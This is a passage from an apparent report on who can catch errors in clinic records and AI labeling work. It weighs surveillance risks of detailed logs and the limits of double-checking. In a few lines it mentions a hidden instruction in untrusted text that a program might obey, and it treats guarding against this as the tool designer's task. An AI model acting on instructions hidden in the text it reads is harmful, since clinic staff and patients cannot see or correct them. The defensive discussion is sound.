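| Documentation of labeling | Company | Helps if a doctor reads it | No | No |
| Reporting channel | Company and contractor | Helps if a labeler notices the gap | Helps only with problems in the form | No |
| Limits on untrusted text | Company | No | No | Help, except against a visible lie |

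The mistyped blood pressure is the hardest to catch, because the number is plausible and nothing else in the record contradicts it. The clinic could avoid the typing by connecting the blood pressure monitor to the record. The wrong label could harm the most patients, but a doctor could find the gap by reading a few pages of instructions before the labeling starts. The company has to guard against the hidden instruction when it designs the tool, since neither the clerk nor the nurse can see the text.

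### Whether records become surveillance

Detailed records could make it easier to blame the people with the least power. A log might show that the clerk changed a number at 4:52 p.m., but not that the clinic had raised the hourly quota that morning. Chappidi and colleagues warn that records kept for accountability can increase surveillance of workers, and in their survey they found evidence of employees resisting such record-keeping. People may also change how they work to suit the records. A clerk who has to give a reason for every correction might type "error" each time, or stop making corrections.

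This is a good reason to limit the records, but not to abandon them. The company can find a gap in the instructions by seeing that three labelers gave different answers, without knowing their names. The contractor could replace names with codes and reveal a name only when there is good evidence that a labeler clicked at random. The clinic needs to know which clerk typed an entry so that it can ask what happened, but it does not need to rank clerks by number of corrections.

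The records should also cover managers' decisions. If the log included the quota, the design of the form and the version of the instructions, an investigator could see the conditions under which a mistake was made. Companies may be reluctant to keep evidence against themselves, so a buyer or regulator may have to require these records.

### Whether more checkers help

Every extra checker also adds to the problem of many hands. The clerk may take less care because the nurse will look at the record, while the nurse assumes that the clerk has already checked it.

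Many errors can also remain after extra checks. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* tested people who copied results from published trials. Double-checking reduced the per-trial error rate from 64.65% to 44.88% for drug trials and from 59.90% to 39.54% for other trials. SCDM's *Measuring Data Quality* (2024), guidance from a professional society for clinical data managers, describes checking all data by hand as neither practical nor efficient.

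The objection is strongest against checkers who see the same information as the person before them. A second nurse who reads the mistyped record would have no new evidence, but someone who measured the patient's blood pressure again could catch a mistake that rereading would not reveal.

Several of the measures prevent mistakes without an extra checker, such as a required question about chest pain, a monitor that sends its reading straight to the record, and a program that cannot act on a stranger's instructions. Somebody still has to design and maintain them, but that is one identifiable task, and it is easier to tell whether someone has done it than whether a tired nurse read her 200th record of the day carefully enough.
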